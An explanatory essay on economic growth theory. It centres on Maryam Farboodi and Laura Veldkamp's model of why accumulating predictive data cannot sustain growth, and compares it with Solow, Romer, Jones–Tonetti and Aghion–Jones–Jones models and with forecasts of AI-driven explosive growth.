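# Maryam Farboodi's work on data and growth, and the debate over AI-driven explosive growth

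## The question: can data and AI make growth speed up without limit?

Maryam Farboodi is an associate professor of finance at the MIT Sloan School of Management who builds mathematical models of how data changes firms, financial markets and economies. Her MIT Sloan faculty profile, *Maryam Farboodi*, lists a 2014 doctorate in financial economics from the University of Chicago and the American Economic Association's 2024 Elaine Bennett Research Prize for outstanding research.

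Part of Farboodi's work bears on a dispute about economic growth, the yearly percentage rise in an economy's output. Output is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, and GDP is its official measure. With Laura Veldkamp of Columbia University, Farboodi studied firms that collect data from their customers and use it to make better predictions, which wins them more business and therefore more data. In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) conclude that this loop cannot keep an economy growing by itself.

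Many people who build AI expect something very different. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30% a year or more. Farboodi's own later work gives such hopes some theoretical support. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which data that automates work, together with growing capital, produces explosive growth. This result is consistent with her earlier one only if the two rest on different assumptions.

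Her public remarks don't do much to reconcile them. In the IMF podcast *Maryam Farboodi on Big Data and Bigger Firms* (2019), she discusses how big data favors large firms and may worsen inequality. In *A Rising Academic Star Tackles Big Data*, a profile by her old university, Chicago Booth, she describes AI as a way of turning big data into predictions but doesn't say how fast it might make economies grow. Readers have to infer her position on explosive growth from the papers.

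### Levels and growth rates

A new technology can make a country richer in two ways. It can raise output once, say by 10%, after which growth returns to its old pace (a level effect), or it can raise the growth rate itself (a growth effect). Over a few decades, a growth effect adds far more to output. At 2% a year, about the recent American pace, output doubles in 35 years. At 7% it doubles every decade, and Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that people who had children at 30 could expect those children to end up eight times richer than themselves. China, Japan and South Korea all had long stretches of such growth, but they were catching up with richer countries and could adopt existing technology. At 30% a year, output would grow almost fourteenfold in ten years.

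Because compounding is hard to picture, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a lot, but it takes only 4.7% growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%.

The historical evidence mostly supports level effects. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reviews 150 years of American innovation, from electrification and the combustion engine to antibiotics and the internet, and observes that apparently none of it changed the country's long-run growth rate. Several of those inventions also made research easier, as people now expect AI to do. But growth might have slowed without a steady supply of new inventions, in which case each of them did matter for the growth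 rate. The record is also short. Output per person barely grew before the Industrial Revolution, so the growth rate has changed at least once.

*Sustained growth* means that output rises by at least some fixed percentage every year, forever. *Explosive growth* means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In the extreme case, called a singularity, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. An economy that grows at 10% a year forever has very fast sustained growth, but not explosive growth.

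### What people forecast

Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). If an economy would otherwise grow at 2% a year, the lowest estimate implies that its output after ten years would be about 1% higher than without AI. The highest implies that its output would grow to 16 times its starting level.

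Near the bottom sits Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, who projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has scenarios that reach 18% growth a year. The article calls this a 25-fold difference, but that sum divides an annual rate by a ten-year total. Acemoglu's figure comes to about 0.07% a year, so the gap is closer to 250-fold. (Korinek's number also belongs to a scenario, which is a weaker thing than a prediction.)

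Such a gap can arise even without rival theories. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's estimate with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. All three economists used the same formula but reached very different answers because they made different assumptions.

The highest growth figures tend to come from people in or near the AI industry. Moll and Imas cite several. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100% a year. Moll and Imas are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They have also bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They argue that double-digit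 growth requires a set of assumptions to hold at once, including fast automation across the entire economy and continued spending on the goods that machines produce.

Another approach infers future growth from companies' own spending on AI. The five largest builders of AI infrastructure made about $380 billion in capital investments in 2025 and are forecast to spend roughly twice that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how productive AI would have to become to justify this spending. They estimate between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra growth in total by 2030, depending on how many further leaps in productivity occur (the paper's introduction puts the top case nearer 40). Their expected long-run growth rate is about 7% a year. This is a clever use of the data, but it measures firms' expectations, which could be wrong.

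AI could speed up growth with hardly anyone noticing for a generation. In a model of automation by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, growth accelerates for the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19% higher in 2060.

### What the economy is doing now

Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the government raised its estimate of growth for July to September 2026 from an initial 3.4% to 4.3%, nearly double the previous quarter's 2.2%. That rate is annualized, so output rose by about 1.1% in three months and would rise by 4.3% if that pace lasted a year. It may well not last, since the same measure was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025.

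Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better guide to technology than GDP, which also rises when people work more. It rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annualized rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The bureau released the quarterly figure on November 5, before the government raised its estimate of GDP, so it could be revised up.

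Business investment in AI helped drive the GDP revision, but building data centers adds to demand whether or not they ever make anyone more productive. Even the demand effect looks modest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the US imports most of the equipment. Adding the stock market boom brings the total to 0.6%. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, though he calls the signs debatable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board judged the effect on productivity small so far and attributed the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI. They did most of that work in June, before the strong third quarter.

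None of this confirms or refutes a forecast of rapid growth in the 2030s. Simone Lenzu of the New York Fed warns in Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) that an overheating economy and one whose capacity is expanding can look identical in the data, often for years.

### Why capital runs out and ideas might not

If the data can't settle the matter yet, the argument has to run through theory, and the theory starts with Robert Solow. In 1956 Solow asked whether an economy could grow forever just by saving and building more machines. Suppose the number of workers and the state of technology stay fixed, and output is

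Y = K^α

where K is capital (machines, buildings and so on) and α is the *capital exponent*, for which economists often use a value of about one third. With that value, doubling the capital raises output by only 26%. Workers with two machines each do not produce twice as much as workers with one.

Now suppose people save 20% of output and 5% of the capital wears out each year. When K = 1, Y = 1, so savings add 0.20 to the capital stock, wear removes 0.05, and capital grows by 15%. When capital reaches 8, output is only 2, so savings and wear are both 0.40. Every dollar saved then goes into replacing old machines, and growth stops. A country that saved more would also stop growing, but at a higher level of output. In Solow's account, lasting growth in living standards has to come from better technology, which he takes as given.

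Farboodi and Veldkamp compare their result with Solow's, arguing that accumulating predictive data, like accumulating capital, cannot sustain growth. Accumulation might fail to sustain growth for two different reasons. *Diminishing returns* means that each extra unit adds less than the one before, though the total may still grow without limit. In the formula above, a million times as much capital gives only a hundred times as much output, but output can still pass any level if capital keeps growing. A *ceiling* is a level that output or quality cannot pass however much of the input you add. For example, the accuracy of a yes-or-no forecast cannot exceed 100%, however much data you have. A ceiling is the stronger condition, so an argument that establishes diminishing returns does not necessarily establish a ceiling.

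Automation matters so much in this debate because it directly counters diminishing returns to capital. Those returns diminish because capital has to work alongside a fixed number of people. If machines can also do the people's work, doubling the machines doubles every input, and α rises to one. Moll and Imas show that a modified version of the textbook Solow model produces a growth explosion by this logic. They accept the mathematics, but have doubts about the real economy.

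Paul Romer offered another way out in work published in 1990 that looked more closely at technology. Only one factory can use a machine at a time, but any number of factories can use the same design for a machine at once, which makes the design *nonrival*. To double a factory's output, you can build a second factory, hire as many workers again, and reuse the old design for free. If you also improve the design, output more than doubles. Economists call this *increasing returns*, meaning that doubling all the inputs, including ideas, more than doubles the output.

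Increasing returns do not guarantee explosive growth, because new ideas require researchers. So far those researchers have been people, and their number grows slowly. Good ideas may also get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. The case for explosive growth through research is that AI systems could do the research, and richer economies could build more of them. The explosion then depends on whether the number of these systems grows fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of research. Data is nonrival, as ideas are, which is one reason to ask whether it behaves more like Romer's ideas or Solow's machines.

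### One test for all the models

The models in this debate have different ingredients, but a single equation can sort their predictions. Let output Y start at 1 and grow according to

dY/dt = g · Y^(1+ω)

The left side is the amount by which output rises per year. Divide both sides by Y and you get the growth rate, g · Y^ω. So g is the growth rate at the start, and ω, the *feedback exponent*, measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the level of output. If ω is zero, the growth rate stays at g forever and Y = e^(gt). For any other value the solution is

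Y = (1 − ωgt)^(−1/ω)

Here is what happens when growth starts at 2% a year:

| Feedback exponent ω | Output after 50 years | Output after 100 years | Growth rate after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 1% |
| 0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 4 | infinite | infinite |

With ω at −0.5, returns diminish without a ceiling: growth fades toward zero, but output never stops rising. No constant ω can represent a ceiling, because growth would have to fall to zero at a finite level of output. With ω at 0.5, the term in brackets reaches zero at year 1/(ωg), which is year 100, and output becomes infinite. The infinity isn't literal, because long before then the economy would run short of something the equation leaves out, such as energy or land. The equation can still be used to work out whether rising output speeds up further growth while the process lasts.

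You can infer little about timing from the sign of ω. If ω is 0.1, the singularity arrives in year 500, and after a century the economy looks much like one with steady growth. Even if ω is 0.5, growth rises from 2% to only 2.2% in the first ten years. American GDP growth went from 0.2% to 4.3% in three quarters, so no one could detect a rise that small.

For feedback alone to raise growth from 2% to 30% within ten years, ω would have to be about 4.7, and the singularity would follow less than nine months later. A forecaster who expects 30% growth for a while, and no singularity, must therefore be assuming something else, perhaps a large jump in g or a feedback that weakens over time.

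The test is easy to apply to Solow's model. If we ignore depreciation and assume people save a fixed share of output, then ω = 1 − 1/α, where α is the capital exponent. When α is one third, ω is −2, so growth fades fast. Automation pushes α toward one, which raises ω toward zero. But even when machines do all the work, ω only reaches zero, and growth is steady. For ω to be positive, something else must accumulate as output grows and make each machine more productive. Ideas could do this, and so could data, since firms generate more data when they produce and sell more.

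## Farboodi and Veldkamp: why data alone cannot sustain growth

Farboodi and Veldkamp ask whether an economy can keep growing just by accumulating data if technology does not improve, the same question Solow asked about capital. By data they mean the records firms get as a by-product of selling, such as customers' purchases, clicks and reviews. Firms use machine learning on these records to predict things like how many people will want a product next month.

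### How data raises quality

Each firm in the model rents capital k and uses it to make k^α units of a good. The goods have quality A, so the firm's output, adjusted for quality, is

y = A · k^α

A product's quality depends on how close the firm's production technique is to the best one for that period. The firm can't observe the best technique, so it has to guess. A carmaker, for example, might have to guess whether customers will prefer blue or green cars.

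Each sale gives the firm a noisy clue about the next period's best technique. Farboodi and Veldkamp measure what the firm has learned by its *stock of knowledge* Ω. This is the precision of its forecast, or one divided by the expected squared error. If the expected squared error is 0.25, Ω is 4. Each new clue adds the same amount to Ω, so Ω works like a count of data points in which old ones count for less.

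Part of what determines the best technique is pure chance, which no data can reveal. Suppose, for illustration, that the highest possible quality is 2 and that chance costs the firm 0.5 on average. Expected quality is then

A = 2 − 0.5 − 1/Ω

When Ω is 1, quality is 0.5. Doubling the stock to 2 raises quality to 1.0, but doubling it again to 4 raises quality only to 1.25, and doubling it to 8 raises quality to 1.375. Even with a stock of a million, quality is just below 1.5, which it never reaches. In this example, data has diminishing returns, and there is a ceiling on the quality it can produce.

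A ceiling on quality also limits output. A firm with better products will rent more capital, but only a limited amount, because α is below one. If α is one third, prices are constant, and the firm maximizes its current profit, then output is proportional to quality raised to the power 1.5. Tripling quality from 0.5 to 1.5 would raise output about 5.2 times, and more data could never raise it further.

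### The feedback loop and the aging of data

Farboodi and Veldkamp call the cycle from better products to more sales to more data the data feedback loop. It works against a second process, in which data goes stale because the best technique keeps drifting. If a firm learned nothing new for one period, its stock of knowledge would become

Ω / (ρ² + vΩ)

Here v measures how far the best technique drifts at random each period, and ρ measures its persistence (at ρ = 1, it has no tendency to return to an average). With ρ = 1 and v = 0.1, a stock of 1 shrinks to 0.91, a stock of 10 to 5, and a stock of 100 to 9.1. No stock can leave more than 10, because the drift adds 0.1 to the expected squared error. Even a firm that knew today's best technique exactly would have an expected squared error of 0.1 tomorrow, which corresponds to a stock of 1/0.1 = 10.

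In Solow's model, machines lose a fixed share of their value each year, but data loses a larger share the more of it a firm has. The rate also depends on what the firm is trying to predict. Data on stock market orders, for example, loses value much faster than data on where customers live.

A firm that collects enough new data each period could still forecast almost perfectly, so aging alone doesn't limit its knowledge. But the firm has to keep replacing what it loses. The table below combines the loop with aging, using the same numbers as before and assuming that a firm with quality 1 collects 2 new units of data per period.

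| Stock of knowledge Ω | Quality | New data | Lost to aging | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.09 | +1.32 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.33 | +1.67 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.24 | 1.14 | +1.09 |
| 8 | 1.375 | 2.35 | 3.56 | −1.21 |

A firm with a stock of 2 gains knowledge faster than a firm with a stock of 1, so at first data brings increasing returns. The gains then shrink, and they stop at a stock of about 6.1, where quality is 1.34. Quality never reaches the ceiling of 1.5, because by then the firm needs all its new data to keep up with the drift.

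During this slow start, a new firm may have so little data that its products can't earn a profit. It may sell at a loss anyway because the sales produce data it can use later. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became very profitable. They explain free apps in a similar way, since customers provide data instead of money.

The loop gives increasing returns to a single newcomer that competes with data-rich firms, not to the whole economy. When all firms start out with little data, good products are scarce and prices are high, so firms produce a lot from the beginning. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's simulation of this case, the economy's growth slows from the start.

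### What growth from data would require

The example has a ceiling because its formula contains one. Farboodi and Veldkamp therefore also consider a broader class of models, in which quality can depend on the forecast error in almost any way, provided that larger errors mean lower quality. Their Proposition 4 states that data can keep growth above a fixed positive rate only if two conditions hold at the same time:

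1. Perfect forecasts would make output infinite.
2. Nothing that matters for production is unpredictable, so that today's data could in principle reveal tomorrow's best technique exactly.

If output had any upper limit, an economy growing by at least 1% a year would eventually pass it, so the first condition must hold. The second is necessary because some unpredictability would always keep forecasts short of perfect. (Here the authors assume that an imperfect forecast can't produce infinite quality.)

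They consider both conditions implausible. An investor who knew tomorrow's prices could become very rich, but a whole society that knew what tomorrow would bring could only produce today what it would otherwise have produced tomorrow, which is a finite amount. In the first draft of *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2019) compared the idea of limitless real gains from perfect forecasts to alchemy. Veldkamp summarized the argument in Columbia Business School's *How Will the Data Economy Grow?* (2020): "perfect forecasts have a finite value, therefore, data yields a finite benefit." Anyone who believes that some of tomorrow's events are truly random must also reject the second condition.

 

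Nonrivalry doesn't change the conclusion. Veldkamp and Chung (2024), in their review *Data and the Aggregate Economy*, agree that it creates a force for increasing returns, which may favor large firms and large economies. But sharing can only make data more abundant. If a firm's stock of knowledge rose from 8 to 8,000, its quality would rise only from 1.375 to just under 1.5. Besides nonrivalry, Romer's argument about ideas required that new designs keep adding to output, without ever reaching a perfect design.

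Proposition 4 leaves open how high the ceiling is, and a distant ceiling would allow a long period of growth. Farboodi and Veldkamp fit the model to US data, using the errors in companies' sales forecasts to measure their stock of knowledge. They estimate that if firms had no data at all, GDP would have been 12% lower in 2003 and 22% lower in 2018. With infinite data, it would have been almost 30% higher in 2003 but only 12% higher in 2018. By these figures, firms had captured less than a third of the possible gain from data in 2003 and about two thirds by 2018. If they captured the rest over ten years, annual growth would be about 1.1 percentage points higher, but only for those ten years.

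These estimates come from a version of the model that assumes a ceiling, so they measure the distance to that ceiling but don't test whether it exists. They also end in 2018, before the current generation of AI. Some of the remaining 12% may be out of reach, because the authors don't separate the learnable part of firms' forecast errors from the unlearnable part.

### How much of the result is assumed

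In their second draft of *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2020) acknowledged that the limit on quality "hard-wired" diminishing returns into the model. Erik Loualiche, an economist at the University of Minnesota, discussed the draft at a conference that month. In his slides, Loualiche (2020) traced the lack of long-run growth to two assumptions, diminishing returns to capital and the limit on quality, and asked why quality should have a limit. If the limit represents what firms can do with current technology, data is mostly a way to estimate demand. If it represents a fundamental limit, like the speed of light, the model restricts growth much less, but nobody can measure the limit.

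Proposition 4 answers part of this well. People who think that predictive data can sustain growth have to explain how perfect forecasts could yield infinite output and why nothing important is random. The proposition doesn't answer Loualiche's other question, how data differs from research and development. Firms also use data to create new products, and his examples included Netflix shows and text written by GPT-3, an early language model.

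Farboodi and Veldkamp keep technology fixed on purpose. In the next version of *A Growth Model of the Data Economy* (2021), they call this a thought experiment and concede that it is unrealistic. Solow's assumption was just as unrealistic but still useful. But we can't use a thought experiment that excludes technological change to predict how much of it data will cause.

Farboodi and Veldkamp have given the growth result less prominence over the years. In the 2019 and 2020 abstracts, they warned that without other improvements in productivity, data-driven growth "will grind to a halt." In the 2021 abstract, they made the milder claim that predictive data alone cannot sustain long-run growth. By 2026 they had dropped the word "growth" from the title and no longer mentioned the long run in the abstract. They now call some of their predictions unsurprising given the assumptions, and they present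 the model mainly as a tool for valuing data. Their main estimate is that US GDP should have been 3 to 6% higher each year from 2003 to 2018, because official figures leave out the data that customers hand over as part of the price. The underlying claim has changed less than the emphasis. Even in the first draft, they wrote that data contributes to growth in the same way as capital and that lasting growth needs innovation.

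### Evidence from Amazon, Bing and online news

For evidence of diminishing returns, Farboodi and Veldkamp cite *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, in which Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) used Amazon's private sales records to study the accuracy of its forecasts. They measured the amount of data by the number of products and by the number of periods each product had been on sale. In theory, errors shrink with the square root of each, so a sales history four times as long should halve the part of the error that comes from having a short history. Forecasts improved with longer histories, but data on more products made almost no difference.

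The square-root rule fits the model well, because quadrupling Ω also halves the typical forecast error. But Veldkamp and Chung report that the accuracy of Amazon's forecasts rose over time even after accounting for the number of products and the length of their histories, which suggests that Amazon's forecasting models were getting better. Farboodi and Veldkamp leave out this kind of progress. In the example above, better forecasting models could reveal that some of the apparent randomness is predictable, which would raise the ceiling from 1.5 toward 2. They couldn't raise it past 2, which is the value with perfect forecasts.

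In a more recent test, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues used internal records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to estimate how its results for new queries improve as it collects more data. They measured quality by the click-through rate, a standard indicator of relevance. The relationship was logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds the same number of percentage points to the click-through rate. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to only 24.8%, a small gain given that Google has about 90% of the world market. This estimate requires strong assumptions, and Allcott and colleagues consider it more speculative than their other findings.

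Returns to data also seem to fall quickly in online news. In the field experiment reported in *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, personalized recommendations engaged readers better than a human editor's choices once the algorithm had enough data about each reader, but the economic value of further data soon declined.

All three studies support diminishing returns, but the model also requires those returns to have a ceiling. A logarithm rises forever, and although a click-through rate can't exceed 100%, Bing is nowhere near that point. The studies also measure forecasts, clicks and reader engagement at single companies. They don't test whether better forecasts could raise the output of an entire economy without limit, so the case for a ceiling still rests mostly on Farboodi and Veldkamp's reasoning.

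### The exception: data used for research

The conclusion changes if firms use data to improve technology. In the main model, a good forecast raises quality for one period, and the firm then has to forecast again. In section 4.3 of the paper, Farboodi and Veldkamp consider a variant in which data helps firms aim their research and each success raises quality permanently:

quality this period = quality last period + step

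More data makes the step larger on average, but even a perfect forecast gives a step of limited size. Suppose the step is 1.5 a year. That is growth of 100% when quality is 1.5, 10% when quality is 15, and 1% when quality is 150. Quality rises without limit, but its growth rate falls toward zero. If capital stays fixed, so that output rises in proportion to quality, the feedback exponent ω is −1.

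Growth in this variant eventually falls below any fixed rate, so data doesn't sustain growth by the standard of Proposition 4, although Farboodi and Veldkamp introduce the variant as a case in which it can. They add that a multiplicative version, in which each step is a percentage of existing quality, could sustain exponential growth. If good data allows steps of 3%, quality can grow by 3% a year indefinitely, and ω is zero.

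Even in this case, growth speeds up only temporarily. As firms gather data, their steps might increase from 1% to 3%, but once forecasts are nearly perfect, the steps stop getting larger and growth settles at a constant rate. Explosive growth would require the percentage steps to keep increasing, and better forecasts can't achieve that if a perfect forecast has a finite payoff.

Farboodi and Veldkamp recommend measuring data used for research separately from other data, much as statisticians already separate research spending from ordinary investment. They also note that the variant makes sense only if transaction records can help firms discover new technologies. In 2020 they doubted this, writing that such records do not by themselves reveal a breakthrough. That year Veldkamp also distinguished human creativity, which she considered limitless, from AI's ability to improve decisions, which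 she considered limited. That distinction is harder to make now that AI systems do research.

Prediction and research also overlap. A system that predicts which molecules will bind to a protein may lead to a new drug. But its data comes largely from laboratories, not from selling more shoes or showing more advertisements, so the feedback loop from sales to data that drives Farboodi and Veldkamp's model would be much weaker.

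## Jones and Tonetti, and Aghion, Jones and Jones: shared data, automated research and growth

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's main model, the benefit of data is limited because firms use it only to predict. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, treat data as a general input to production, without that limit. They also let firms share data, which makes nonrivalry much more important.

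### One firm's data, used by every firm

Their running example is the self-driving car. Every mile that customers drive in one company's cars produces data that can improve those cars. Because data is nonrival, the same data could improve every rival's cars too. Each firm's output is

Y = D^η · L

where D is the data it can use, L is its number of workers, and η is the data exponent. Jones and Tonetti use 0.06 for η, based on a guess that data earns no more than about 5% of GDP. With that value, doubling the data raises output by 4%, and a million times as much data raises it only 2.3 times. Returns diminish steeply, but enough data could still take output past any level.

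Doubling the workers alone doubles output, so workers and data together have increasing returns. Each unit sold also creates a unit of data, which strengthens these returns slightly. If a firm's workforce grows by 1%, output first rises by 1%, the extra data adds 0.06%, the data from those extra sales adds 0.0036%, and so on. With η = 0.06, the total increase is 1/(1 − η) percent, or about 1.064%. The additions shrink quickly because η is small. If η were one or more, they would never shrink, and output would be infinite.

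Sharing changes how much data a firm gains when the economy grows. In the model, starting a firm takes a fixed number of workers, so a country with twice the people has twice as many firms, not bigger ones. If firms keep their data to themselves, each firm in the larger country has no more data than before. If they share, each has at least twice as much. In the long run, output per person then grows at the rate

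[1/(ε − 1) + η/(1 − η)] · n

where n is population growth and ε is the elasticity of substitution between products. The term with ε is there because more people create more kinds of products, which buyers value. The term with η is the contribution of shared data. With ε = 4, η = 0.06 and n = 1%, growth is 0.40% a year, against 0.33% if firms don't share. (Jones and Tonetti set n at 2%, which gives 0.79% and 0.67%.)

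Jones and Tonetti take population as given, and in their model output per person would stop growing if the population did, however widely firms shared their data. The increasing returns from data, like those from Romer's ideas, therefore don't guarantee explosive growth.

Sharing has a much bigger effect on the level of output. In Jones and Tonetti's numerical example, people consume only half as much under a ban on data sales as under the best possible policy. The economy has about 100,000 firms, and sharing gives each one more than 50,000 times as much data, so even a tiny exponent is enough to double output. The example is meant as an illustration, not an estimate for the United States.

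### What is a smaller error worth?

The formula D^η leaves out the step that Farboodi and Veldkamp consider essential, in which data improves a forecast and the forecast improves production. If a perfect forecast has a finite value, data can't raise output without limit, although the formula implies that it can.

Jones and Tonetti reply that they chose the formula partly for convenience, and they suspect that the gains from sharing would remain even with a ceiling. This is plausible for the level of output, at least while firms are far from the ceiling. But it can't be right for long-run growth, because once firms had nearly all the data they could use, more would add almost nothing, and growth would fall back from 0.40% to 0.33%.

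Jones and Tonetti also cite evidence from image recognition, where error rates kept falling as the number of training images rose from 10 million to 300 million. Each doubling of the data cut the error rate by 5 to 6%, and in the largest study the improvement showed no sign of leveling off. Farboodi and Veldkamp also expect errors to keep shrinking, but they disagree with Jones and Tonetti about how much smaller errors raise productivity. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, productivity rises tenfold if it equals one divided by the error rate, but by less than 1% if it equals one minus the error rate. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge they don't know which relationship holds, so the image data can't rule out a ceiling on productivity.

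Some improvements are worth far more than the change in error suggests. For example, a car that makes few enough mistakes no longer needs a driver. But a taxi company can remove the driver only once, so this gain raises the level of output without raising its long-run growth rate, unless machines keep taking over new tasks.

### Automating goods and research

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, study what happens when machines do keep taking over tasks, including those of researchers. They first circulated the paper in 2017 and published it in 2019. (Charles Jones is also the Jones of Jones and Tonetti.)

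They assume that production combines many tasks, each done by people or by machines, and that tasks are complements, meaning that ε is below one. Suppose output depends equally on two tasks and ε is 0.5. Then

Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task completed. If both are 1, output is 1. If machines raise X₁ to 10, output rises to 1.8. If they raise it to a million, output is still just below 2, because people are still completing only one unit of the other task. That task is a weak link. The economist William Baumol described a related pattern in 1967: industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while those that improve slowly take up more of it.

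Research has weak links too, so if AI automates some research tasks only once, human researchers still limit total research output, and in most cases the economy gets only a level effect. If AI automates a constant share of the remaining research tasks every year, the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Ideas can then grow at a steady rate without population growth, as long as capital grows fast enough to supply the machines.

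Automating everything has more dramatic effects, and Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. This happens when machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving. Output is then Y = A · K, and its growth rate is

g + sA − δ

where A is technology, g is its growth rate, s is the share of output saved, and δ is the share of capital that wears out. Suppose g is 2%, s is 20%, δ is 5%, and A starts at 0.4. Growth is 5% at first, 13% after 35 years, and 29% after 70.

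Type II is a singularity, which can happen when machines do all the research, even if people still produce the goods. Machines create ideas, ideas raise output, and some of the output goes into building more machines. But this also requires that past ideas make new ones easier to find.

### Explosion without full automation

A singularity might not require machines to do everything. Suppose that output and new ideas are

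Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^β · A^φ

where A now stands for the stock of ideas. Here β is capital's exponent in research, which rises as machines do more of it, and φ measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. The numbers of workers and researchers are fixed. The condition for an explosion takes three steps:

1. If people save a fixed share of output, capital tends to grow in proportion to output. That makes K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
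2. Substituting this into the research equation gives a growth rate of ideas proportional to A^(β/(1−α) + φ − 1).
3. This rate rises as ideas accumulate if the exponent is positive, which means β > (1−α)(1−φ).

The outcome then depends heavily on φ. A common estimate is −2, which means that after the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. The condition becomes β > 3(1−α). If α is one third, the usual estimate, β would have to exceed 2, but it is only 1 even when research is fully automated. With φ at −2, automating research can cause an explosion only if α is above two thirds, about double the usual estimate. If α is 0.7, for example, β has to exceed 0.9, so a β of 0.95 is enough.

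Even past the threshold, a singularity can be far off. In the last example, the feedback exponent ω is roughly β − (1−α)(1−φ), or 0.05, so starting from 2% growth, the singularity would be about a thousand years away.

The condition is correct, but its published proof contains a mistake. In an annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones marks the proof's last step as wrong, credits Phil Trammell with a correct proof, and links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

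It is more fragile economically, because it requires ε to equal exactly one. At that value, a large enough supply of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. If ε is below one, a single essential task that only people can do is enough to prevent the explosion.

Machines can also be weak links. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. Good ideas may also run out, even if AI takes over research. Aghion and colleagues write that AI could replace the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond."

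### How long weak links could delay an explosion

The theory allows almost any outcome, so the timing has to be estimated from data. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how fast automation has progressed and project it forward. Because no official statistics record which tasks machines do, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade.

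By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti combine this with official data on output, wages and profits, and estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation had stopped in 1950 but the existing machines had kept improving, the economy would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

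They set ε at 0.3, citing the fall in computers' share of national income from 4.3% in 2000 to about 3.0% now, despite enormous growth in computing power. When something becomes abundant and its share of income falls, other things are probably holding output back.

This low value of ε limits how much AI can raise output. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. If AI made it infinitely productive and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by 2% with ε at 0.5 and by less than 1% with ε at 0.3. With ε at 0.3, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by less than 20%. With ε at 0.75, however, the same change would more than triple output. The calculation leaves out anything that unlimited software or thinking might help people invent, so it is a poor guide to the long run.

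For the long run, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. The newest results are in Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May. He presents two scenarios:

- **Continuing the past.** Automation follows its historical pattern. Income per person in 2060 is only about 15% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%. The January draft had put this gain at 19% and the March draft at 13%. In March, growth reached just 2.5% by 2075.
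- **Moore's Law everywhere.** Machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. In the March draft, where growth was somewhat slower, income became infinite around 2060 unless people always had to do some essential tasks.

In the slower scenario, growth eventually explodes if machines come to do every task, but ends up near 0.5%, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, if people must always do 3% of tasks. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so we could infer very little from steady growth in the 2030s or 2040s about whether growth will explode later.

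In the faster scenario, growth starts at 4.7% in 2020 and rises from there, but recent American growth has been about 2%. The scenario makes more sense as a path that could start later than as a forecast for specific years.

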